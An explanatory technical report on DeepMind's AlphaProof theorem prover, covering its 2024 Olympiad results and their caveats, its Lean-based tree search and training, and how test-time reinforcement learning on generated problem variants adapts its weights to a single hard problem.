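# Test-time reinforcement learning in AlphaProof: does training on each problem retarget the agent or the training procedure?

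## What is AlphaProof, and what did it do during the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad?

AlphaProof is a computer system that finds proofs of mathematical statements. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, then presented the system on 25 July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned to find them by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, on millions of problems. Most such systems stop learning before anyone uses them, but AlphaProof keeps training on its hardest problems. It generates variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs it finds. Its developers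 call this test-time reinforcement learning, or test-time RL.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A textbook proof leaves gaps for the reader to fill. Lean allows none. Every step has to follow from earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms, as the official textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains. A complete theorem with its proof can still be very short:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
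  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem in Lean. For any propositions p and q, if h is a proof that both hold, then q and p both hold. The proof follows the word `by`, and each of its lines is a tactic, a single proof step. Between tactics, the proof state consists of the available facts and the goals still open. At the start, the available fact is h and the only goal is `q ∧ p`. The tactic `constructor` splits that goal into two, first q and then p. The next line proves q with the right half of h, and the last line proves p with the left half, which leaves no goals. If `exact h.left` had come right after `constructor`, Lean would have reported an error, because the left half of h proves p and the open goal was q.

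The tactics build a full proof object, which a core program called the kernel checks. Independently written checkers can check it again, according to *The Lean Language Reference*. It therefore doesn't matter how the tactics were found. A system can guess them, and a bad guess wastes only time. Lean is attractive for machine learning because it reliably checks every attempt without a human grader.

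The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) includes AlphaProof's proof of a problem from the 2020 Olympiad. Four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1. The proof uses two tactics. The first introduces the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means from Lean's mathematical library, which here yields aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second passes the remaining polynomial inequality to `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure that searches for a suitable combination of known inequalities, with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints.

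A person might have written that proof, but others look like nothing a person would write. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a thread that the AlphaProof engineer Eric Wieser opened on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Floris van Doorn worked through the opening of AlphaProof's solution to the second 2024 problem. The proof starts with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and the whole substantive argument is in the base case. The induction is unnecessary but harmless, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

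The Lean kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement misrepresents the problem, a valid proof of it doesn't solve the original problem. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 Olympiad problems, warns in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* that the risk of such mistakes is high when nobody has checked the statement by writing a formal solution to it.

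### Training, inference and AlphaZero

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. AlphaProof's proof network has three billion of them. Given a proof state, it proposes tactics and estimates how hard that state is to finish. During training, a program compares the network's output with the output it should have given and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the difference. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful choices more likely, so nobody has to supply the right outputs in advance.

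Inference is the use of a trained network with its weights fixed. Two people who ask the same chatbot different questions normally use identical weights, and their answers differ because of the questions and some randomness in the sampling. Developers usually train a network for weeks, freeze its weights and then run it many times. A system with frozen weights can still give better answers when it has more time, because it can search through more possibilities.

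AlphaProof's learning method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, and the search uses both to decide which lines of play to examine further. Because the search looks ahead, its moves are somewhat better than those the network would choose alone. In training, AlphaZero plays against itself, choosing moves by search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the moves played and the results of the games. The improved network makes the search better, and the new games train the network again. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*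 (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random weights and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a match against an outside opponent, AlphaZero still searches before each move, but its weights no longer change.

In AlphaProof, a proof state corresponds to a board position, a tactic to a move, and a proof that Lean accepts to a win, but there is no opponent. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) describes AlphaProof as repeatedly competing against itself, which fits chess better than proofs. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, described it more accurately on the forum as "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean".

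The chess programs could generate their own practice games, but AlphaProof needed problems written in Lean, and few existed. DeepMind's team adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, each in many different ways. This produced some 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Many translations must have been wrong, but those that happened to be false were still usable exercises, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. The researcher Jason Rute took this point from a talk by DeepMind's David Silver. This main training ran for weeks before the Olympiad.

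### The contest in Bath

The 2024 Olympiad took place in Bath, England, in July. Its 609 contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. DeepMind entered two systems. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a program for geometric deduction, worked on the geometry problem, and AlphaProof worked on the other five.

| Problem | Subject | System | Points |
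|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| P5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

Joseph Myers and the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers graded the solutions under the Olympiad's rules. The two systems scored 28 out of 42, the top of the silver range. Gold began at 29, and 58 contestants reached it. Only five contestants solved P6. Gowers told reporters that the system had sometimes found "a magic key", a clever idea that opened up the problem. He added that how it did so needed further study, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024).

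AlphaProof had help with both the problem statements and the answers. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, without the Gemini translator that had produced the training problems. P1 asks for all real numbers α with a certain property, so a proof cannot begin without a candidate for that set (the correct one is the even integers). Wieser confirmed van Doorn's guess that the theorem statement given to AlphaProof had a blank where the answer belonged. To fill such blanks, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a public model that could also run Python code, for hundreds of candidate answers, which AlphaProof then had to prove or refute. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), another of Wieser's forum threads, a reader quotes the passage of the 2025 paper on these guesses, which included the right answer for every problem that needed one (P1, P2, P5 and P6). AlphaProof found no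 proof for P5 even though the correct answer was on the list. The 2024 announcement credited AlphaProof with determining the answers, which was generous, since Gemini proposed them and AlphaProof tested them.

The largest caveat is time. DeepMind reported that one problem was solved within minutes and that the others took up to three days. Axios attributed the quick solution to AlphaProof, but it was more likely the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Scientific American reported that some of AlphaProof's solutions took more than 60 hours, while contestants get nine hours for the entire exam. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked on the forum whether anyone could claim a silver medal this way, since the students would also have solved more with three days. Gowers agreed that they would have scored higher, but thought the result was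 well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do. Both points seem right. Hours are also a poor measure of effort for a system that can run on many chips at once, and DeepMind did not give the number of chips in its announcement.

AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems, P3 and P5. Scientific American suggested that such problems are hard to express in Lean, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Wieser later confirmed that the team had Lean statements of both. The proofs themselves seem to have been the greater obstacle. Myers's full Lean solution to P5, written that autumn, was longer than any Olympiad solution in the two main public collections, and his solution to P3 was longer still. *alphaproof and the imo* is more critical, arguing that the medium and hard problems AlphaProof missed were the ones that demanded deeper understanding and creativity. However,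 AlphaProof did solve P6, which nearly every contestant failed to solve, and six problems are too few to settle the question.

### Training during the contest

DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it had kept the training loop running while AlphaProof worked on the Olympiad, which matters more for this report than the medal. The system made up variants of each problem and trained on the proofs it found for them until it had solved the original problem. A day after the announcement, Rute was still wondering on the Lean forum whether the system had spent three days only searching an enormous tree or had also learned from the single problem, and others had to point him to DeepMind's statement. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli later gave examples of variants in a podcast, which Rute (2024) summarised for the forum, such as the same claim restricted to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below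 some bound.

On the day of the announcement, Wieser deflected technical questions by promising more soon. Apart from Silver's talk, which circulated on the forum in October 2024, outsiders had little technical information until *Nature* published the paper on 12 November 2025. By then Google had turned to a different approach for that summer's Olympiad, a Gemini model that worked without Lean. In the abstract, Hubert and colleagues describe test-time RL as generating and learning from millions of problem variants "at inference time", for "deep, problem-specific adaptation".

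The phrase "test-time reinforcement learning" is close to a contradiction under the usual division of labour, in which learning stops before inference. When a network is frozen, the same weights are used for each new theorem statement, so it is natural to describe the system as one agent with a new target. This description does not fit AlphaProof on its hardest problems. Days of training on variants of P6 changed its weights, so the network that finally proved P6 differed from the one main training had produced, and the Lean text of P6 had shaped it. Is a system that trains itself on each problem one agent that receives a new target, or a procedure that makes a new agent each time?

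## How does AlphaProof look for a proof with its weights fixed?

AlphaProof uses test-time RL only on its hardest problems. On the others, it keeps its weights fixed, like the systems described above, and only searches for a proof. Test-time RL starts from the same agent.

### The proof network

The proof network is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots. Its encoder, which has 18 processing blocks, reads the text of a proof state, and its 24-block decoder writes a tactic. Chen and Jiang (2026) report in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that the network has 30 billion weights, but Hubert and colleagues, who built it, give three billion in their supplement.

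The network also estimates how many more steps a proof state needs and expresses the estimate as a negative number. A value near zero means the proof is almost finished, and a large negative value means many steps remain or the state is a dead end.

AlphaZero could start from random weights because a chess program can list the legal moves, and even random legal moves produce a game. Tactics are text, and random text is almost never valid Lean. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, by Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, describes the same obstacle in an earlier prover from Meta, where a randomly initialised model would never produce a valid tactic and so would have no successes to learn from.

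DeepMind's team therefore trained the network in two stages before any reinforcement learning. They first pre-trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, this text was all mathematics and code, and the network practised predicting the next token and filling in missing passages. They then trained it on 300,000 state-tactic pairs from Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean's users have written together. Each pair consists of a proof state and the tactic that a person used there. The second stage lasted only 500 training steps, compared with three million for pre-training. With 4,096 examples per step, that is about seven passes through the pairs.

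Extracting such pairs takes some work, because people write Lean proofs to be compact. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built an open prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search, and they first had to break Mathlib's proofs into small steps. For example, their tool splits a line that performs several rewrites into separate rewrites. It could not reliably convert 9.53% of the library's tactic proofs.

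### A tree of proof states

AlphaProof sends each tactic to Lean immediately, so each new proposal starts from a proof state that Lean has returned. Many recent provers instead write a whole proof before sending it to Lean, so the model has to predict what each of its own steps will do to the proof state.

The search keeps these states in a tree. The theorem statement gives the state at the root, and each tactic leads from one state to the next. The search grows the tree through simulations, each of which starts at the root and follows one tactic at each state until it reaches a state that the search has not yet expanded. The network proposes six tactics for that state and estimates its value. Lean runs the tactics, and the search drops the ones that fail and adds the states produced by the others to the tree. The search then uses the value estimate to update the running averages along the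 path, which affects its choices in the next simulation.

Six tactics is a small number, since any state allows an unlimited number, and some of the six may be duplicates. In a representative run of NanoProof, 32% of states ended up with fewer tactics than intended because the network had proposed the same one more than once. If none of a state's six tactics is useful, the search can waste thousands of simulations below that state.

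This is a greater danger in mathematics than in chess. AlphaZero plays a move and then searches again from the new position, whereas AlphaProof builds a single tree for the whole theorem without committing to any step. Kripner and Straka give this as the reason for progressive sampling, which lets the search sample more tactics at states it has already expanded. Hubert and colleagues list two constants for it, C = 0.01 and α = 0.6.

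These look like the constants of progressive widening, a common rule that allows a state roughly C·Nᵅ options after N visits. *IneqAgent* (2026), a prover for inequalities in Lean, sets C to 1 and α to 0.5, which under that rule gives ten options after 100 visits. With AlphaProof's constants the threshold is far lower, and reaches 1 only after about 2,150 visits. Since a state starts out with six tactics, the threshold probably counts rounds of sampling rather than individual tactics. If so, the network would sample a state a second time only after some two thousand visits, and a short search would use only the first samples.

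### Choosing which tactic to follow

At each state on the way down, the search follows the tactic with the highest score. AlphaZero's rule, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Theorem Proving* applies to proofs, adds a bonus for neglected options to the average value found so far. With the version of the exploration factor that AlphaProof's constants point to, it reads:

```text
score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

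c(s) = c_init + ln((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base)
```

Here s is a proof state and a is one of its tactics. Q(s, a) is the average value of what the search has found after taking a. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability the network gave a before any search. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken a from s, and N(s) is the total over all tactics at s. The factor c(s) sets the weight on exploration. AlphaProof uses c_init = 0.001 and c_base = 3,200, so c(s) is about 0.08 after 250 visits and about 1.8 after 16,000.

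The rule is a heuristic. According to *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), its bonus grows with the square root of N(s), while the bonus in the older rule UCB1, which has a firmer theoretical basis, grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of N(s).

Two more of AlphaProof's constants adapt the rule to proofs. The value discount of 0.99 presumably turns the number of remaining steps into a score between 0 and 1, so a state ten steps from the end would score 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state sixteen steps from the end about 0.85. The prior temperature of 200 flattens the probabilities the network assigns to tactics. If AlphaProof follows the usual recipe of raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, a tactic with a 50% prior would get only about 3% more weight than one with a 0.1% prior. The priors would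 then mostly affect which six tactics enter the tree, and the ranking of those six would depend mostly on the values.

As an invented example, suppose a state has two tactics, each with a prior of one half. Tactic A has an average value of 0.90 and 90% of the visits, and tactic B has 0.85 and the other 10%. After 100 visits, A scores 0.902 and B scores 0.865, so the search stays with A. After 10,000 visits with the same averages and shares, A scores 0.908 and B scores 0.921, so the search switches to B. With these constants, AlphaProof first follows its best line almost greedily and explores others only after thousands of simulations on that line without a proof.

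### When one goal becomes several

Some tactics replace a goal with several new ones, all of which need a proof. Induction is the standard case. Lample and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that if n ≤ m then n + k ≤ m + k, which one can prove in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem add_right (n m k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
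```

The tactic `induction k` leaves two subgoals. The first is the claim for k = 0, which is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. The second is the claim for k + 1, with the claim for k available as an extra fact, called `ih` here. In the search tree, the state before the induction is an ordinary node, where one successful tactic is enough. The induction produces an AND node, where every branch has to succeed.

An AND node takes the value of its hardest subgoal. Suppose the network values the first subgoal at −1 and the second at −6. The AND node then gets −6, and the induction tactic gets −7 because it adds a step. Chen and Jiang add that the search first explores the subgoal with the worst value, since the length of the longest branch determines the result. Another constant, a multiplier of 64 on the prior at AND nodes, presumably makes the search explore the easier-looking subgoals too, in case the network's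 estimates of difficulty are wrong.

Suppose the search now tries `exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih` on the second subgoal and Lean accepts it. This tactic adds one to both sides of `ih` and closes the branch in one step. The first subgoal closes with `exact h`. The finished proof has three tactics, but AlphaProof scores it −2 because it scores proofs by the depth of the proof tree, which is two here.

Lample's team instead uses probabilities of success as values, and the value of a split goal is the product of the values of its parts. Two subgoals that each have a 50% chance of success have a combined value of 25%. Under AlphaProof's rule, two subgoals of six steps each have the same value as a single six-step subgoal. Lample's product is the more cautious measure of whether the search will find a proof, because every extra subgoal is another chance to fail, but it assumes that the subgoals succeed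 or fail independently. AlphaProof's depth measure favours tactics that break a problem into many pieces, which helps because the search can work on the pieces separately and reuse whatever it proves.

The search can't always make that separation. For example, one can prove a ≤ c by proving a ≤ b and b ≤ c for some number b. If a tactic creates these two subgoals before b is chosen, Lean carries b as an unknown in both, and a value that makes one provable may make the other unprovable. Kripner and Straka keep such goals together in a single node until a later tactic fixes the unknown, after which the goals can be separated.

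Scoring by depth also favors one powerful tactic over several simple ones. The tactic `omega`, which decides statements about whole numbers with addition and inequalities, proves the theorem above in one step for a score of −1. AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of the 2020 Olympiad inequality is consistent with this incentive. Some of its other published proofs put long chains of operations on a single line, which adds no more depth than a simple step. *Reap* (2026), an open Lean prover with a similar tree search, similarly shifted during reinforcement learning toward fewer decisions per proof and more work inside each tactic.

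The incentive doesn't remove every unnecessary step, as the pointless induction on the number 12 showed. NanoProof uses the same depth score, and in a representative run its clean-up procedure could still shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

### Main training

After the two preparatory stages, the network could imitate the steps that people take in Mathlib. It became strong through main training.

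The problems were the 80 million Lean statements from the Gemini-based translator, around 80 versions of each original problem. Chen and Jiang say the original problems range from middle school to Olympiad level. The translator also produced false statements, which AlphaProof could still learn from. For example, if the original problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x and the translation omits "positive", the Lean statement is false, because it fails at x = −1. A proof of its negation is as good a training example as any other proof. Hubert and colleagues give a "disprove rate" of 50% for main training, which presumably means that AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts.

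Each successful search yields state-tactic pairs, which go into a store that holds up to 60 million of them. The network trains on stored pairs to become more likely to propose the tactics that worked. A finished proof often contains tactics that the network had rated unlikely and that were found only through search, so after training on them the network starts the next search with better guesses. Throughout training, Hubert and colleagues took 10% of the examples from the original Mathlib pairs. Kripner and Straka similarly mix in human-written proofs to keep training stable. Main training ran for a million steps, and if each step used 4,096 examples, the network saw about four billion examples.

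Most of the 80 million statements would have made poor practice at any given moment. The easy ones teach little and the hardest consume search time without yielding a proof. The matchmaker, the component that picks the next problem, assigns every statement a weight according to its record:

| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting: few attempts so far, or mixed results | 1.0 |
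| Undecided: still neither proved nor disproved | 0.1 |
| Fully proved: proved many times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The supplement sets two counts for these categories, 8 and 12. According to Kripner and Straka, whose matchmaker follows AlphaProof's, a statement keeps its full weight for its first eight attempts. After that, its weight falls to a tenth if no attempt has succeeded, and to a thousandth once twelve attempts in a row have succeeded.

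If a million statements were interesting and the other 79 million fully proved, about 93% of attempts would still go to the interesting million. Fully proved statements probably keep their small weight because a later search may find a shorter proof, which the scoring rewards. NanoProof explicitly follows this reasoning and also reduces the weight of any theorem that already has a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists. Disproved statements drop out permanently, which loses little because many of them must be faulty translations.

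The matchmaker also sets the length of each search. A new statement gets 250 simulations, and each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. The budget is about 1,200 simulations after ten failures and reaches the limit after 27, by which point the statement has used about 100,000 simulations in total. Starting small saves compute because a short search resolves most of the easy statements, so only statements with repeated failures need a long one.

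### Problems instead of opponents

Chen and Jiang call this process self-play, as many people do, but the name fits only loosely. A chess opponent wants the opposite result and punishes mistakes. Lean makes no moves of its own. It applies whatever tactic it receives by fixed rules, and the same tactic in the same state always gives the same outcome.

The nearest thing to an opponent is the AND node. Lample and colleagues point out that theorem proving can be treated as a two-sided game in which the prover picks a tactic and an imaginary adversary picks the subgoal the prover has to face. AlphaProof values a split by its hardest part, which matches that picture. However, the adversary exists only in how the search tree calculates values, and it never improves because it isn't trained.

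Self-play also raises the difficulty as a program improves. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, always meets an opponent of its own strength. AlphaProof instead trains on a fixed collection of problems, whose difficulty doesn't change. The matchmaker compensates by favoring problems that the current network can prove only some of the time. But the supply is limited to those 80 million statements, and possibly none of them resembles the problem that someone later wants solved.

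### Any Lean statement as input

After main training, AlphaProof needs only a theorem statement to look for a proof. Lean turns the statement into an initial proof state, and the search starts from there. The network uses the same weights for every problem, and attempting one problem doesn't change them. If it receives the theorem about n + k and then P6 from the 2024 Olympiad, only the text at the root of the search tree differs.

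AlphaProof can also be given a false statement, and its search for a proof will then run until the budget is gone unless the system also tries to prove the negation.

AlphaProof can receive any statement, but it can't necessarily prove it. A statement needs definitions, and Chen and Jiang say DeepMind gave P4 to AlphaGeometry 2 because Mathlib has thin coverage of Olympiad-style plane geometry. AlphaProof can work on geometry that Mathlib does cover. For example, the supplement includes its proof of a problem about the midpoints of segments joining two circles, from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

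With the weights fixed, AlphaProof can only put more computation into a problem by searching longer. More simulations let the search follow a promising line further or return to a tactic it had explored little, and in a very long search the network may propose new tactics at states the search has visited often. But these proposals still come from the same network, so if it gives a tactic the proof needs a probability close to zero, thousands of extra simulations will probably never produce that tactic.

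## What happens when AlphaProof trains on a single problem?

Test-time RL can change the proof network's probability of writing a given tactic, which a longer search leaves unchanged. Suppose a proof needs a tactic that the network would write once in ten thousand tries. AlphaProof samples six tactics at a new proof state, so it has a 0.06% chance of trying the needed one there. If further training raised the tactic's probability to 5%, six samples would include it about 26% of the time. Test-time RL aims for such increases by training the network on variants of the target problem.

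According to Chen and Jiang, training on a single problem typically starts when the general agent can't prove a new Olympiad problem within a limited search budget. AlphaProof then begins a new training run from the main-training weights, practicing only on the target problem and its variants. The proofs found in this run update the weights for that problem only, according to the blog Lemmata, which draws on a talk by the AlphaProof researcher Thomas Hubert. The next hard problem starts from the main-training weights again.

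### Why the target problem is not enough

AlphaProof learns from proofs that Lean has accepted, so training on the target alone would teach the network nothing until a search found a proof. If some variants are easier than the target, AlphaProof can prove those first, learn from the proofs and move on to harder ones. Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Rute (2024) guessed in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* that the method worked this way. In the same forum thread, Kevin Lacker compared it to how people try n = 1, 2 and 3 first when they face a complicated formula in n.

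Rute also gave a reason to train instead of running more searches. Two branches of a search tree, or two separate trees, may get stuck on the same kind of subgoal, and neither benefits from what the other has found. Storing finished results helps only when the exact same subgoal recurs, but training can also help with similar ones. He wrote this before DeepMind had published any details, and he knew of only one earlier paper, on the TacticZero system, that used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

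The storage method is still in use. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes an agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which language models draft Lean proofs with gaps and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. AlphaProof's results go into a shared cache, so the agent does not have to search for a proof of the same gap twice. The cache does not help with a new gap that is only similar.

### Writing the variants

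Test-time RL needs a complete theorem statement as its target, so a problem that asks for an answer must first get one. P1 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. With the correct answer filled in, the even integers, a Lean version of the target could read:

```lean
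theorem target (α : ℝ) :
    (∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊k * α⌋) ↔
      ∃ m : ℤ, α = 2 * m := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. A language model then writes statements related to this one. Kohli described three kinds of variant in his podcast interview, and they fit P1 well enough to show what a variant can contribute. The versions below are illustrations, not a record of what AlphaProof tried.

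The easy half of P1 is to show that every even number α = 2m has the property. The sum is then 2m(1 + 2 + … + n) = m·n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. The network learns how to handle the sum from a proof of this half.

One variant makes the same claim only for rational α. It looks simpler but is hardly easier to prove than the original, because the usual argument doesn't depend on whether α is rational.

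One variant restricts α to numbers below a bound, such as 0 < α < 1, and asks for an n where the property fails. The first n with nα ≥ 1 works. All the earlier terms round down to 0 and the last one rounds down to 1, so the sum is 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2. This variant contains most of the idea needed for the full problem. Adding 2 to α raises the sum by n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n, so it's enough to treat the numbers from −1 up to 1, and a similar choice of n works for the negative ones.

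Chen and Jiang also list variants in which the language model generalises the target or transfers it to an analogous setting, and variants in which a program makes small changes to the assumptions. A generalisation claims more than the target does, but it is sometimes easier to prove. For example, direct induction fails to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square, because knowing that one sum is a square isn't enough to show that the next one is. Induction easily proves the stronger claim that the sum equals n².

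Chen and Jiang also count removing a condition as a simplification, which is doubtful. Removing a condition makes a statement stronger and may make it false. For example, x + 1/x ≥ 2 is true for positive x but false for negative x.

Special cases can help a prover even if it doesn't train on them. Baba, Liu and colleagues (2025) built Prover Agent, which writes auxiliary lemmas for a Lean problem, including special cases and facts that follow from the assumptions. They report that these lemmas help it find a proof strategy. It solved 88.1% of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean. These results support AlphaProof's choice of variants but not its training on them, because Prover Agent doesn't retrain its models for each problem.

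### One run of the loop

Test-time RL can be written as a short program:

```text
network  = the proof network after main training
variants = statements that a language model writes around the target
store    = empty

repeat until the target is proved or the compute budget is spent:
    the matchmaker picks the target or a variant,
        and sets a number of simulations
    search for a proof with the current network
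    if Lean accepts a proof:
        add its state-tactic pairs to the store
    else:
        double the simulations for the next attempt at this statement
    train the network on a mix:
        75% pairs from the store, 25% supervised examples
```

The program lists the steps in order, but in main training many searches run at once while the network trains. Test-time RL presumably works the same way.

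Suppose the matchmaker picks the bounded variant of P1. Searches with 125 and then 250 simulations fail, and a third with 500 finds a proof. Lean accepts it, and each step goes into the store as a proof state paired with the tactic that worked there. In one pair, the state contains the facts 0 < α and α < 1, and the tactic supplies 1/α, rounded up, as the value of n. Training on this pair makes the network more likely to write that tactic in the same state and in states with similar text. When the matchmaker returns to the target, the search starts from the same root, but the network now proposes different tactics further down.

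Proofs of variants affect the proof of the target problem only by changing the network's weights. Google DeepMind's announcement and the later accounts describe training on these proofs, and none of them describes AlphaProof citing a proved variant as a lemma. P6 of the 2024 Olympiad, about a function f that satisfies one of two equations for every pair of inputs, is consistent with this. A human solution builds up general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice and that f(0) = 0, and each of these would make a natural variant. According to Lemmata, AlphaProof's proof establishes no general facts about f and works through a very long set of cases. If AlphaProof did practise on such facts, they do not appear directly in the final proof.

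In main training, the matchmaker weights each statement by its record, and a statement that has failed repeatedly falls to a tenth of the full weight. If test-time RL applied that rule unchanged, with a million variants at full weight, only about one attempt in ten million would go to the target. The loop could hardly succeed at that rate, so AlphaProof probably reserves a share of its searches for the target, although Hubert and colleagues list no such share among the matchmaker settings in their supplement.

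The loop ends when Lean accepts a proof of the target itself. AlphaProof found no such proof for P3 or P5, so if the loop ran on those problems, it must have ended for lack of time or computation.

### How many variants

Published counts of the variants differ widely. Hubert and colleagues report millions in their abstract, while Boulay, Moulin and Chai give hundreds of thousands for a target problem in their course slides. According to the reader's notes in *AlphaProof Paper*, a language model rewords the question thousands of times.

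The abstract carries the most weight because the people who built the system wrote it. However, it describes test-time RL on "the most difficult problems" in general, so its count may cover several problems together. For example, ten problems with 300,000 variants each would make three million, and the slides and the abstract would both be right. The figure in the notes is probably imprecise, and so is the word "rewords", since Kohli's variants make different claims from the original problem.

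The number of variants matters because even one attempt at each takes a lot of computation. At 125 simulations per attempt, 300,000 variants take 37.5 million simulations, and three million take 375 million. Even 37.5 million simulations would be enough for more than 2,300 searches of the target problem at 16,000 simulations each, the longest search that main training allows. AlphaProof uses that computation to train its network on variants instead.

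### What changes from main training

Hubert and colleagues publish the settings for both kinds of training side by side. The blank cells here are also blank in their supplement.

| Setting | Main training | Test-time RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supervised examples | 10% | 25% |
| Source of supervised examples | 300,000 pairs from Mathlib | The same pairs, plus samples from the main-training model |
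| Pairs held in the store (replay buffer) | 60 million | 20 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 | |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of attempts to disprove | 50% | |
| Trust count | 8 | 5 |
| Simulations in the first search | 250 | 125 |
| Growth after each failure | × 1.17 | × 2 |
| Limit on simulations | 16,000 | |

The supplement gives the values but not the reasons for them, so most explanations have to be inferred. A network that trains for days on variants of one inequality will keep seeing the same few kinds of proof state, and it may get worse at everything else, including steps that the target turns out to need. Mixing in older material is a common defence. Supervised examples have this role, and they make up a quarter of the examples in test-time RL, against a tenth in main training. In main training they come only from Mathlib's human-written proofs, but test-time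 RL adds samples from the main-training model. These presumably show what AlphaProof could do before it began to specialise, including much that no person taught it.

The store is probably smaller because the task is narrower. If a proof yields ten pairs on average, 20 million pairs come from two million proofs, which is plenty when all the problems are similar. If new pairs replace the oldest ones, as is usual, a smaller store also drops early proofs sooner, so the network trains mostly on recent proofs rather than clumsier ones from the start of the run.

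The strangest entry is the number of training steps, which is 2.5 million for one problem, compared with one million for all of main training. At 4,096 examples per step, that would be about ten billion examples for a single problem, compared with about four billion for the 80 million statements in main training. Yet Chen and Jiang put main training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computation on one of Google's AI chips), while the largest test-time budget in the supplement is 500 TPU-days. These figures are hard to reconcile unless test-time RL uses smaller batches or 2.5 million steps is a maximum that runs seldom reach.

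Training needs some batch size, so a blank cell can't mean that the setting didn't exist. The main-training value most likely carried over, but the step count is a reason to doubt this, at least for the batch size. The blank for attempts to disprove matters more, because a language model that generalises freely will write some false statements. If AlphaProof tries to disprove variants as well as prove them, it can learn from the false ones. If it doesn't, every attempt at a false variant fails, and the next attempt uses twice as much compute.

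### Why the budget doubles

Like main training, test-time RL starts with short searches and lengthens them after each failure, but its schedule is much steeper:

| Failures so far | Next search, main training | Next search, test-time RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 125 |
| 1 | about 290 | 250 |
| 2 | about 340 | 500 |
| 3 | about 400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 550 | 4,000 |
| 7 | about 750 | 16,000 |
| 27 | 16,000 | |

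In main training, the search budget after n failures is 250 × 1.17ⁿ simulations, and it reaches 16,000 after 27 failures (ln 64 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26.5). In test-time RL, the budget is 125 × 2ⁿ, and it reaches 16,000 after 7 failures. If test-time RL has no limit on simulations, the search after ten failures would get 128,000.

The seven failed searches of test-time RL use 125 + 250 + … + 8,000 = 15,875 simulations in total, while the 27 in main training use about 100,000. When the number of simulations doubles with each search, all the earlier failures together use slightly fewer than the next search. When it grows by 17%, they use about six times as many as the next search once the searches are long.

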